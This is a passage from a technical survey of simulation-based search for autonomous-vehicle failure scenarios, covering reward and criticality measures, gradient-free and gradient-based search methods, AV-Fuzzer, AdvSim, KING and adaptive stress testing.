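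Discounting can distort the ranking too. In training, researchers usually multiply each step's score by a factor that shrinks with time. With V-Max's factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 80 counts for 45% of its full penalty. A search that used the discounted sum would favour early crashes over equally serious late ones.

### Sanity checks on published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues found in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023) that many published rewards rank a crash above standing still. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly with the original researchers' help. They devised eight sanity checks for rewards. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

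| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping: points for a style of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 publications used such points |
| 2. Wrong order: a higher score for the drive that people consider worse | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| 3. Too much tolerance for risk | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
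| 4. Loopholes that a trained system exploits | No catastrophic cases; one racing system kept to the centre of the track because the reward favoured it |
| 5. Missing outcomes | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| 6. Counting the same outcome twice | No count given |
| 7. Tuning the reward by trial and error until training goes well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| 8. Incomplete description of the training problem | 9 of 10 publications |

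The third check works out how often a vehicle may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. At the break-even point,

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total score of a drive and p is the share of drives that succeed. Suppose parking scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 10, and a crash halfway scores −50. Then p is 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. That is 50 kilometres plus the 5 driven before the crash, so the reward favours driving even if the vehicle crashes every 55 kilometres. To demand 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash score at about −500,000.

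Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a driver who crashes roughly 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues had put the figure at 4,666 times in their 2021 preprint. One of the nine rewards was meant for a racing video game, so road safety is the wrong standard for it.

With a high crash penalty, a system that still drives badly may learn never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A search doesn't train the driving system, so the tester can make the penalty as high as necessary from the start.

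Reward shaping causes a different problem for a search. One of the reviewed rewards penalised lane changes, which would discourage the vehicle from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A search for low reward could therefore return scenarios in which the vehicle was right to change lanes.

Even a simple outcome can be difficult to score. The 2021 preprint considers measuring progress at each step as

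(L_{t−1} − L_t) / L₀

where L_t is the length of route remaining and L₀ is its length at the start. The values add up to 1 over a completed trip. But a service that always drops passengers halfway would average 0.5, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the cancellations for their own commutes.

They also suggest expressing all outcomes in money, so the terms don't need arbitrary weights. At 20 dollars an hour, the 30-second wait behind the van costs 17 cents. If one in a hundred near misses like the cyclist's ended in a crash costing 100,000 dollars, the near miss would cost 1,000 dollars, and the search would keep the cyclist. The hard part is then estimating those odds and damages.

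### Measuring how close a rollout came to a collision

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) object that driving rewards have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions, which ignores the risk of the actions that lead up to a crash. They propose a risk-aware objective instead. They focus on training, but a graded signal is even more necessary in a search, because a yes-or-no score provides no trend to follow before the first collision. For example, if a collision occurs only when each of six parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range, only one scenario in a million produces a collision.

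V-Max's evaluation score has a similar limitation. Charraut and colleagues follow nuPlan in multiplying a set of pass-or-fail terms by a weighted sum of driving quality. The score is zero if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road, runs a red light or covers no more than 20% of the human driver's distance. This works for comparing driving systems on thousands of recorded scenarios, but it is less useful for a search, because a scrape at walking pace, a head-on crash and a long wait could all score zero. The weighted sum includes time to collision only as a test of whether it stayed above 0.95 seconds, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 seconds has no effect.

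Criticality measures give a number to how dangerous a situation was. The simplest is the minimum distance,

d_min = min d(t), over all times t in the rollout

where d(t) is the gap between the vehicle and another road user. It gives the search a slope to follow, but it ignores speed. Passing a parked car with 80 centimetres to spare is normal at walking pace and alarming at 70 km/h.

Time to collision, or TTC, takes speed into account. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, defines it as the time until two objects collide if both keep their current velocity. For one vehicle following another,

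TTC = gap / closing speed

A vehicle driving at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car moving at 5 metres per second, has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. The search would minimise the lowest TTC in the rollout.

But TTC can understate danger. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second only 5 metres apart, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, although the time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed) is only 0.17 seconds. TTC can also overstate danger. A car that creeps towards a wall at half a metre per second from half a metre away has a TTC of 1 second, the same as a car 20 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second. A search that used TTC alone might fill its results with parking manoeuvres. Foretellix also lists the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, which is Δv² / (2d), as in the cut-in example. It is 0.25 m/s² for the slow car and 10 m/s² for the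 fast one.

Post-encroachment time, or PET, suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it:

PET = t_enter − t_leave

If a pedestrian leaves the vehicle's path at 4.0 seconds and the vehicle reaches that spot at 4.6, PET is 0.6 seconds. Unlike TTC, PET requires no assumption about future motion, because it is calculated from what actually happened. However, it is undefined if the vehicle stops before the crossing point, even if the vehicle had to brake as hard as it could. A search therefore needs another measure for those rollouts, such as the minimum distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian.

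### Temporal-logic robustness

Some safety requirements are rules about a whole rollout, such as "always keep at least 2 metres away". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its robustness value, ρ, measures by how much a rollout satisfied or broke the rule. For this one,

ρ = min (d(t) − 2), over all times t

Take a short rollout in which the vehicle passes a pedestrian:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
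|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| d − 2 (m) | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The smallest value in the last row is −0.3, so the vehicle broke the rule by 30 centimetres. If its closest approach had been 2.4 metres, ρ would have been +0.4. A search can use ρ directly as the reward. It falls gradually as the vehicle gets closer and drops below zero exactly when the vehicle breaks the rule, which is the property that Corso and colleagues want a score to have.

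The same method handles more complicated rules. "Always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" a maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The rule "whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres, drive slower than 5 metres per second" means that at every moment either the distance is above 10 or the speed v is below 5:

ρ = min over t of max(d(t) − 10, 5 − v(t))

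If a pedestrian is 8 metres away and the vehicle is moving at 6 metres per second, the two values are −2 and −1. The larger is −1, so the vehicle is breaking the rule by 1 metre per second.

That formula compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects the result. Testers can divide each quantity by a typical range, but those ranges then act much like the weights in a sum. The minimum also depends on a single moment. If the vehicle in the table later passed a second pedestrian at 1.9 metres, moving them closer would not lower ρ until the gap fell below 1.7 metres.

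### How severe the collision is

Minimum distance is zero in every collision, so it gives the search no direction once it has found one. A severity term can take over from there. Zoox's US patent 12,037,013, filed in October 2021 and granted in July 2024 according to Justia, includes such a term in a reward for training. The abstract of Pasternak, Linscott and colleagues, in *Automated reinforcement learning scenario variation and impact penalties*, bases impact severity on velocity, angle, interaction area or some combination of them. (The patent also changes how often training uses each scenario.)

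The abstract gives no formula, but basic mechanics explains why these quantities matter. Crash energy grows with the square of the relative speed. If two cars both drive at speed v and their directions differ by an angle θ, their relative speed is

v_rel = 2v · sin(θ/2)

If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, their relative speed is 30 metres per second head-on, 21 at a right angle and 2.6 when their directions differ by 10 degrees. The contact area affects how the force spreads through the car. A smaller area isn't always safer, because a narrow overlap at one corner can bypass the structures meant to absorb the impact. The abstract doesn't specify how the area changes the penalty.

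A search could combine distance with a severity score S(x) as follows:

R(x) = d_min if there is no contact, and −S(x) if there is

The reward now keeps falling as the outcome worsens from a near miss to a light bump to a serious crash. But without a limit on how unlikely a scenario can be, the search would probably give every road user the highest speed allowed.

Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) at the delivery-vehicle company Nuro estimate severity even for encounters that ended safely. They take a conflict between two road users from sensor data and simulate other ways it could have unfolded, using a probabilistic model of how people are expected to behave. They then use crash models to estimate the probable injury or property damage from the difference in velocity at each simulated collision, and call the result fractional collisions. A method like this could supply the odds and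 damages needed to put a value on the cyclist's near miss.

Severity also determines which scenarios are worth keeping. *Methodology for determining maximum injury potential for automated driving system evaluation* recommends test scenarios whose potential collisions are severe enough to show whether a system can avoid serious injury. Zoox (2026) combines severity with likelihood in the main metric of its safety case, the estimated number of miles per potential collision, injury or fatality event. A search can't minimise this metric in a single rollout because it describes a whole fleet's driving. However, the severity of each simulated event could serve as the reward.

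### Searching several objectives at once

A tester who cares about both delay and distance can avoid weights by keeping the two scores separate. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as bad on every objective and worse on at least one. The search keeps every scenario that no other dominates, a set known as the Pareto front. Here are the van and the cyclist again, with two more invented scenarios:

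| Scenario | Delay | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 30 s | 3.0 m |
| Swerving cyclist | 0 s | 0.3 m |
| Bus pulling out | 10 s | 1.4 m |
| Car door opening | 5 s | 1.5 m |

The bus dominates the car door because it causes a longer delay and a smaller gap. The van, the cyclist and the bus don't dominate one another, so the search keeps all three.

The bus would never be the worst case under a weighted sum. It scores below the van only if a metre of gap counts for more than 12.5 seconds of delay, and below the cyclist only if a metre counts for less than 9.1 seconds. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a tester who reran the search with many weights would still miss the bus case.

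The van stays on the front, so the search still returns traffic jams, but they no longer displace the near misses. The method works less well as the number of objectives grows. If the objectives are independent, one random scenario dominates another with a probability of one in four for two objectives, but only about one in a thousand for ten. With ten objectives, nearly every scenario is on the front, and the search has little basis for choosing which to develop. Two or three measures of danger, such as the smallest gap and the impact speed, are usually more useful than the full list of terms in a driving reward.

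## Gradient-free search over scenario parameters

A gradient-free search proposes some scenarios, runs them, and uses the rewards to propose the next scenarios. The methods differ mainly in how much information they keep between rounds. Random sampling keeps nothing, while Bayesian optimisation keeps every result and fits a statistical model to them. Keeping more can reduce the number of rollouts needed, but it also adds assumptions about how the reward depends on the parameters, and those assumptions tend to fail as the number of parameters grows.

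### Random and quasi-random sampling

Random sampling draws each scenario independently from the allowed ranges. A tester needs 59 rollouts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the lowest-scoring 5% of scenarios, and 299 for the lowest 1%. These numbers don't depend on how many parameters the scenario has. Random sampling also works with discrete choices, such as the type of weather. But if one scenario in 100,000 is a failure, nearly all of the lowest 1% are safe.

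Independent draws also leave gaps. If a tester divides the range of friction into ten equal parts and draws ten values, three or four of the parts will typically receive none. Latin hypercube sampling draws exactly one value from each part and pairs the parts of different parameters at random. Quasi-random sequences keep the points evenly spread as more are added. The Halton sequence, for example, starts with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of the range, so a search over friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 would try 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The tester can stop at any time and still have fairly even coverage of each parameter. Covering all combinations evenly is still infeasible when there are many parameters.

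Many simulators return a slightly different reward each time they run the same scenario, because simulated sensors add random noise or because parts of the driving software run in parallel and finish in a varying order. The lowest reward found is therefore partly luck. If 100 scenarios are equally dangerous and the reward varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the lowest of the 100 rewards will be about 7.5 metres below the true value on average. Every search that keeps the lowest scores has this problem. Rerunning the most promising scenarios helps, since the average of nine reruns has a standard deviation of only 1 metre.

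### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over scenarios. In the simplest version this is a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter. One round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the distribution.
2. Run them and compute their rewards.
3. Select the lowest-scoring scenarios, often the bottom 10 or 20%, as the elite.
4. Set the means and standard deviations to those of the elite.

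Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts to brake 50 metres before a stationary truck. The search varies the friction coefficient μ and the grade G. The reward is the distance left when the vehicle stops, which follows from the braking formula:

R = 50 − v² / (2g(μ + G))

A negative value is the extra road the vehicle would have needed, so it means a collision. A batch of four scenarios might look like this:

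| μ | G | Reward (m) | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 20.9 | No |
| 0.6 | +0.03 | 17.6 | No |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | −13.7 | Yes |

The two elite scenarios have a mean of μ = 0.45 and G = −0.06. A scenario with these values scores about −2.3, so the vehicle hits the truck at roughly 4 metres per second. The mean of all four scenarios would have scored 11.4.

The standard deviations also fall, from 0.11 to 0.05 for μ and from 0.04 to 0.02 for G. In this example the vehicle crashes whenever μ + G is below about 0.41. If the search draws both parameters independently from normal distributions, about 16% of scenarios end in a crash before the update and about 63% after it.

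Four scenarios are far too few in practice. A realistic search might draw 100 per round for ten rounds, for a total of 1,000 rollouts. The main danger is that the spread shrinks too early. If it halves every round, the standard deviation of μ is below 0.004 after five rounds, and the search can no longer reach other kinds of failure elsewhere. Engineers usually slow the shrinkage by mixing old and new values. With 70% of the new standard deviation and 30% of the old one, the spread of μ would fall to about 0.07 instead of 0.05. Even then, a single bell-shaped distribution can't concentrate on two separate groups of failures at once.

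With many parameters, chance plays a larger part in each update. If ten scenarios form the elite, the mean of a parameter that has no effect on the reward still moves by about a third of its standard deviation. With 200 parameters, much of the change in a round may be random. Averaging over the elite does, however, reduce the effect of a noisy reward.

For a discrete choice, the method keeps a probability for each option. If fog starts at 25% and appears in 12 of 20 elite scenarios, its probability rises to 60%. An option that appears in none of them would drop to zero and never be sampled again, so testers give every option a small minimum probability.

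### CMA-ES

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, also draws scenarios from a normal distribution, but it keeps track of how the parameters vary together. It draws each scenario as

x = m + σz

where m is the current mean, σ is an overall step size, and z is a random vector with covariance matrix C. If low friction and downhill slopes tend to occur together in the best scenarios, C records this, and later scenarios combine the two more often.

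CMA-ES also measures the spread of the elite scenarios from the old mean, rather than from their own mean as the cross-entropy method does, so the spread reflects how far the search has just moved. In the braking example, suppose the old mean was that of the four scenarios, μ = 0.55 and G = −0.02. The spread of μ in the elite is then 0.11 instead of 0.05, so the search would keep taking large steps towards slippery downhill roads. In practice, CMA-ES mixes only part of each new estimate into C, because a handful of scenarios can easily suggest a false pattern.

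The usual batch size is 4 + 3 ln(n), rounded down, where n is the number of parameters. That gives 6 scenarios for two parameters and 19 for 200. A search over a few dozen parameters typically needs hundreds to thousands of rollouts. The main difficulty in larger problems is learning the covariance matrix, which has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, or 20,100 for 200 parameters, and can take tens of thousands of rollouts to learn in full. Some versions learn only the spread of each parameter and ignore correlations between parameters.

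CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the rewards, so one extremely low value can't dominate an update. Noise matters when it changes the ranking, and a larger batch reduces this effect. CMA-ES handles discrete choices poorly. If the search rounds a continuous number to get the number of lanes, small steps all round to the same value and the reward stops changing. When there are only a few options, a tester can run a separate search for each.

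### Genetic algorithms and AV-Fuzzer

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of complete scenarios. Scenarios with lower rewards are more likely to survive into the next generation. The algorithm creates new scenarios by crossover, which combines parts of two scenarios, and by mutation, which changes one part at random. This suits discrete choices well, because the algorithm can replace a braking manoeuvre with a lane change without needing intermediate values between them.

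Crossover is useful when a scenario consists of separable parts. Suppose one scenario contains a van that blocks the left lane, and another contains a car that brakes hard ahead. Neither causes a collision, but a scenario with both leaves the autonomous vehicle no room to swerve. A genetic algorithm can find the combined scenario by copying all of a road user's parameters from one scenario into the other, even if each road user has many parameters.

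AV-Fuzzer is an early example for full driving software. (A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it many altered inputs.) In each scenario, other vehicles follow their lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down towards a target of between 0 and 41 metres per second. Li and colleagues score the driving system by its safety potential,

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. This resembles the reward in the braking example, except that the simulator measures it four times a second and the search minimises the lowest value.

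Each manoeuvre mutates with a probability of 0.3, and two scenarios swap a vehicle with a probability of 0.4. AV-Fuzzer adds two features to this basic algorithm. When it finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and tries close variants of that scenario at twice the mutation rate. When the score no longer improves on the average of the last five generations, it restarts by generating 1,000 random candidates and keeping those whose projected paths differ most from every earlier scenario, a comparison that needs no rollouts.

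The experiment tested Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. Each method had ten hours on a freeway and ten in a city. Rollouts took 3.6 minutes on average, so ten hours allowed only about 167.

| Method | Freeway, 10 hours | City, 10 hours | Types of failure in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

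In one type of failure, a car overtakes Apollo, cuts in and slows down. Apollo doesn't anticipate the cut-in and hits the car from behind. In another, Apollo plans a long curve around two slow cars. When the cars speed up, Apollo keeps to the plan, drives between two lanes and hits one of the cars.

AV-Fuzzer has a clear advantage over random manoeuvres, but its advantage over adaptive stress testing is less certain, since two equally good methods would produce a split of 13 to 5 or wider about one time in ten. That calculation also assumes independent failures, while AV-Fuzzer searches around near misses and so tends to find similar ones. The number of distinct failure types is better evidence. AV-Fuzzer found all five types within the first 20 hours, and the next 180 hours produced 46 more failures but no new type. Apollo may have had no other types in these two settings, or the manoeuvres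 allowed in the search may have been unable to produce them.

Genetic algorithms are still the usual choice for driving fuzzers, according to *SimADFuzz* (2024), which lists DriveFuzz and Doppel as examples. *AdvFuzz* (2024) uses a genetic algorithm to test Apollo 8.0 and excludes violations that other vehicles caused. Its baselines include AV-Fuzzer and a random method.

A genetic algorithm typically needs hundreds or thousands of rollouts, because it has no model of how the reward depends on the parameters and learns only from which scenarios survive. Noise can let a harmless scenario survive because of a single low reward. Rerunning the survivors in each generation prevents this but leaves fewer rollouts for new scenarios.

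### Bayesian optimisation

When a single rollout takes minutes, it can be worth using extra computation to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to all the scenarios and rewards so far. The surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts a scenario's reward without simulating it. It is usually a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Its predictions rely on similar scenarios having similar rewards.

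Suppose a tester expects a reward of 20 metres, give or take 10, and the first rollout scores only 5. Let the similarity between two scenarios be

k = exp(−r² / (2ℓ²))

where r is the difference in friction between them and ℓ is the distance over which rewards tend to stay similar, here 0.1. If another scenario differs by 0.05, then k is 0.88, and the model predicts 20 + 0.88 × (5 − 20) = 6.8 metres with an uncertainty of 10 × √(1 − k²) = 4.7 metres. If it differs by 0.3, k is almost zero and the prediction goes back to 20 metres, give or take 10.

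An acquisition function then decides which scenario to run next. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new rollout would lower the best reward so far. Suppose the lowest reward is 2 metres, and the model offers two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 1 m | 0.08 m | 0.1% |
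| B | 6 m | 5 m | 0.60 m | 11.5% |

The search runs scenario B, although its predicted reward is higher, because the model's prediction for B is very uncertain and the actual reward could be much lower. After the rollout, the model updates its predictions and the search selects the next scenario to run.

This method often needs only tens or a few hundred rollouts, and the model can allow for random variation in each reward. As a rough guide, it works well up to about 20 parameters. With many more, most scenarios are far from all earlier ones, and the model can predict little about them. Li and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing a genetic algorithm. The method also does poorly when the reward jumps suddenly, because its assumption that similar scenarios have similar rewards then fails where it matters. Discrete choices need a special measure of similarity, since values such as "clear",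 "fog" and "rain" don't lie on a numerical scale.

Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek applied the method to driving in *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* (2019). They tested a camera-based driving system in CARLA in two scenarios with two other road users. The search chose the routes of these road users, aiming to minimise the closest distance between them and the vehicle. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that uses neural rendering, in which a neural network generates the images of a scene.

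*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) presents Bayesian optimisation as a way to reduce the number of simulations needed to find critical scenarios, within a framework for virtual testing and vehicle type approval. Engineers could then repeat those scenarios on a proving ground.

### AdvSim's comparison of search methods

Two scenarios are too few to show how well a search works in general. For evaluation, AdvSim altered 409 six-second scenes of recorded city traffic in North America. In the main experiment, Bayesian optimisation changed the path of one other vehicle by adjusting its starting state, its acceleration and the curvature of its path. The new path could not collide with other road users or with the human driver's recorded path, so at least one way of avoiding a collision remained.

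Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems. The table gives the share of scenes in which each collided within five seconds.

| Driving system | How it plans | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | Imitates human drivers directly | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | Predicts a cost for each possible position | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | Learns how to weigh hand-written safety costs | 12.1% | 31.6% |
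| P3 | Predicts which areas others will occupy | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, or 2.4 times the original rate. (The paper's "over 200% more" seems to mean over 200% of the original rate.) The evaluation was open-loop, so these rates don't measure how often a vehicle that can react would crash. Each system received one second of lidar data, planned the next five seconds, and could not revise the plan, which probably explains why even P3 collided in one of every 12 unaltered scenes.

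Wang and colleagues also compared five search methods on P3. NES and Bandit-TD estimate a gradient by trying small changes. The random search, unlike the plain random sampling described above, adds or subtracts a change in one direction at a time and keeps the changes that help.

| Search method | Rollouts | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
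| NES | 400 | 19.1% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimisation came first despite having the smallest budget, so the unequal budgets don't explain its lead. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of parameters and to an objective function that changes too abruptly for estimated gradients. Bayesian optimisation beat the genetic algorithm by about five points, but a gap of that size may depend partly on the settings, since Bayesian optimisation scored 28.5% here and 32.0% in the main experiment on the same driving system.

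The choice of reward mattered at least as much. When Wang and colleagues replaced their own objective with closest distance, the objective Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek had used, the collision rate dropped from 32.0% to 13.5%.

The collision rate fell from 33.5% when the search altered two vehicles to 26.9% when it altered five. In principle, a search that controls five vehicles could leave four of them nearly unchanged and do about as well as with one, so the decline suggests that the search did not explore the larger space effectively. Wang and colleagues note that they sampled only a limited number of paths for each vehicle and that plausible combinations are harder to find with more vehicles.

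The scenarios were also quite specific to the driving system. Those found for IL caused collisions in only 6.8% of scenes when P3 drove, which is lower than P3's collision rate in the original scenes. Scenarios found for P3 transferred best, causing collisions in 22 to 26% of scenes with the other three systems. A tester who keeps old scenarios as regression tests should therefore also run a new search after a major software change.

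Retraining P3 with AdvSim's scenarios reduced its collision rate in altered scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%. Extra training on difficult recorded scenes, without any search, reduced it to 21.1%.

### Zoox's fuzzer and its surrogate patents

Published experiments mostly test research systems or open software, but a Zoox talk at Black Hat gave some indication of how often such a search succeeds on a commercial driving system. In *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands*, Hu, Gupta and de Nicola (2025) started from more than 300 complex real-world situations. Their fuzzer moved the remote operator's suggested waypoints forwards or sideways, or changed when the vehicle should start reversing. It used feedback on the vehicle's behaviour in each rollout to create the next input.

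More than 50,000 variants produced three valid collisions, all in simulation and with outdated software. The vehicle was pulling out of a parking space in one, reversing into an intersection in another, and turning right among other traffic in the third. The collision rate was about one per 17,000 rollouts, compared with about one per 26 in AV-Fuzzer's test of Apollo. These rates can't be used to rank the driving systems, because the fuzzers changed different inputs and Zoox's vehicle stayed in control while it followed the guidance. But a search can take a lot of computing time when failures are rare. If each rollout took 3.6 minutes, as in AV-Fuzzer's simulations, 50,000 of them would take 125 days on one machine.

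Small teams can also use fuzzing to find faults. In *APSFUZZ*, Bu, Dai and colleagues (2025) fuzzed automated parking systems and reported five root causes of faults to the developers, who had fixed one by publication.

Zoox also holds patents on skipping some rollouts entirely. The method in one of them, US 11,767,030 (listed by Justia), first selects parameters systematically, without random sampling, to determine a region of the parameter space worth simulating. It then generates further scenarios by random sampling and simulates only those inside the region. If 6% of 10,000 sampled scenarios fall inside, the tester needs 600 further rollouts instead of 10,000.

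In the patent *Probability calculation of encountering scenarios using emulator models* (Kavalar, 2024), engineers simulate some points in the parameter space and fit a surrogate model to them. Bayesian optimisation then chooses more points to trace a contour around the region where rare events occur. The surrogate can estimate how probable that region is without a rollout for every scenario. In the braking example, the contour would be the line μ + G = 0.41, and a few dozen rollouts near it would be enough to trace it well.

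In both approaches, if the first set of rollouts misses a small pocket of failures, the region or contour will exclude it, and later rollouts may never cover it. A tester can guard against this by simulating a random sample of the excluded scenarios. The patents' abstracts include no error rates or savings.

### The objection that gradients work better

None of the methods above uses the exact gradient, the set of derivatives of the reward with respect to each parameter. In *KING* (2022), Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues argue that black-box searches struggle to cause collisions reliably, and that obtaining a gradient doesn't require a fully differentiable simulator.

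KING runs the scenario in closed loop, then uses the chain rule to compute how each earlier steering or acceleration command to the other cars affected the distance between the vehicle and the nearest of them. This is possible because it moves the other cars with the kinematic bicycle model, which is differentiable. The calculation ignores how the driving system would respond to a change in those commands, but that response occurs in the next rollout, so the search can correct for it step by step.

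The main experiment tested AIM-BEV, a driving agent that receives a perfect top-down map of its surroundings. It covered 80 routes in CARLA, each with one, two and four other cars, for a total of 240 scenarios. Each rollout lasted 20 simulated seconds at four steps per second. Each car had two parameters per step, so a scenario had 160 to 640 parameters. Every method had 180 seconds of computing time per route on one graphics card. A search succeeded if it caused a collision while the other cars stayed on the road and did not hit each other.

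| Method | One car | Two cars | Four cars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| SimBA (greedy random search) | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% |
| KING | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% |

KING beat the best black-box method by 14 percentage points. The sophisticated black-box methods did about as well as random search. CMA-ES succeeded in 164 of the 240 scenarios, random search in 160 and Bayesian optimisation in 156. Chance could easily produce the difference between CMA-ES and random search.

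The number of parameters probably explains much of this. With four cars, CMA-ES completed only about 120 iterations in 180 seconds, while its covariance matrix for 640 parameters has more than 200,000 entries. Bayesian optimisation faced eight to 32 times as many parameters as it usually handles well. It came first in AdvSim, where the search space was much smaller. A guided search will therefore probably help a tester more when the scenario can be reduced to ten meaningful numbers than when the search controls every car at every step.

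Failures were also common in this experiment. Random search succeeded on two-thirds of the routes, which left limited room for a better method to improve. Random search took an average of 9.7 seconds of computing to cause a collision in half of all the scenarios, and KING took 7.8, so KING's advantage lay mostly in the harder scenarios. AV-Fuzzer's results on Apollo, where random manoeuvres caused one failure in 20 hours, suggest that guidance matters more when the driving system is harder to break. The comparison would be worth repeating on a current driving system, with the same budget for every method and failures that random sampling seldom finds.

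The KING paper considerably weakens the usual objection to its method, that gradients need a differentiable model and most testers don't have one. KING caused collisions in at least 80% of four-car scenarios with TransFuser, a driving agent that uses camera and lidar images for which CARLA provides no derivatives. On AIM-BEV, using the full gradient, including the driving agent's response, even lowered the success rate from 82.5% to 79.2%, because each iteration took longer.

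KING's gradient covers only the motion of other cars, since that is all its kinematic model contains. It doesn't show how to change friction, slope, fog or the number of lanes, so a search over those parameters still needs a gradient-free method. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the driving agent's response to matter more as agents become more robust, so KING's shortcut might work less well on the systems that most need testing.

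They used the scenarios for retraining too. They collected about 300 collisions that a rule-based expert driver could avoid, held back a fifth of them for testing, and fine-tuned AIM-BEV in three ways:

| Training data | Collisions in held-back KING scenarios | Collisions at busy CARLA intersections |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 100% | 17.5% |
| Regular traffic only | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
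| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

More training on regular traffic alone accounts for over half of the drop from 100% to 28.6%. The other cars follow fixed paths in these tests, so an agent can avoid some collisions just by driving a little differently. The results at the intersections are more convincing because KING did not generate those intersections. Training on more regular traffic brought no improvement there, while adding KING's scenarios cut the collision rate by more than half.

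## Search that is learned: reinforcement learning and language models

The gradient-free methods begin from scratch with each starting scenario. A thousand rollouts with a pedestrian at one crossing don't help the search at another, where the lanes are wider and the vehicle arrives faster. A learned search stores what it learns in the weights of a model, usually a neural network, and that model can then propose changes at crossings it was not trained on.

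Training the network takes many rollouts. Suppose CMA-ES needs 1,000 rollouts per starting scenario, while a network needs 100,000 rollouts of training and then ten per starting scenario. The network uses fewer rollouts in total after about 100 starting scenarios, so it would greatly help a tester with a library of thousands but not one with a dozen.

A network can also choose moves during the rollout. At each step it receives the current situation and outputs the next move of a pedestrian or a car, so the attack can respond to what the driving system does. This mapping from situations to moves is called a policy. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error to increase the searching agent's total reward, which is separate from the driving system's reward R(x).

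### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known method of this kind in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely ways for two or three planes to come dangerously close. Their argument for considering likelihood applies equally to cars. A failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming driver can swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment, so a developer learns little from knowing only that one exists.

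The method treats a rollout as a sequence of decisions:

1. The simulator is in some state s_t, which includes the driving system and everything around it.
2. The searching agent chooses a disturbance a_t. This can be any quantity that would otherwise be random, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading.
3. A model of ordinary behaviour gives the probability density of that disturbance, p(a_t | s_t).
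4. The simulator moves to the next state. The rollout ends at a failure or after a fixed number of steps.

The agent looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

p(a₀ | s₀) · p(a₁ | s₁) · … · p(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

among all sequences that end in a failure. Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward for the agent:

| Moment | The searching agent's reward |
|---|---|
| The rollout ends in a failure | A constant, R_E |
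| The rollout ends without a failure | −d, where d is the distance by which it missed |
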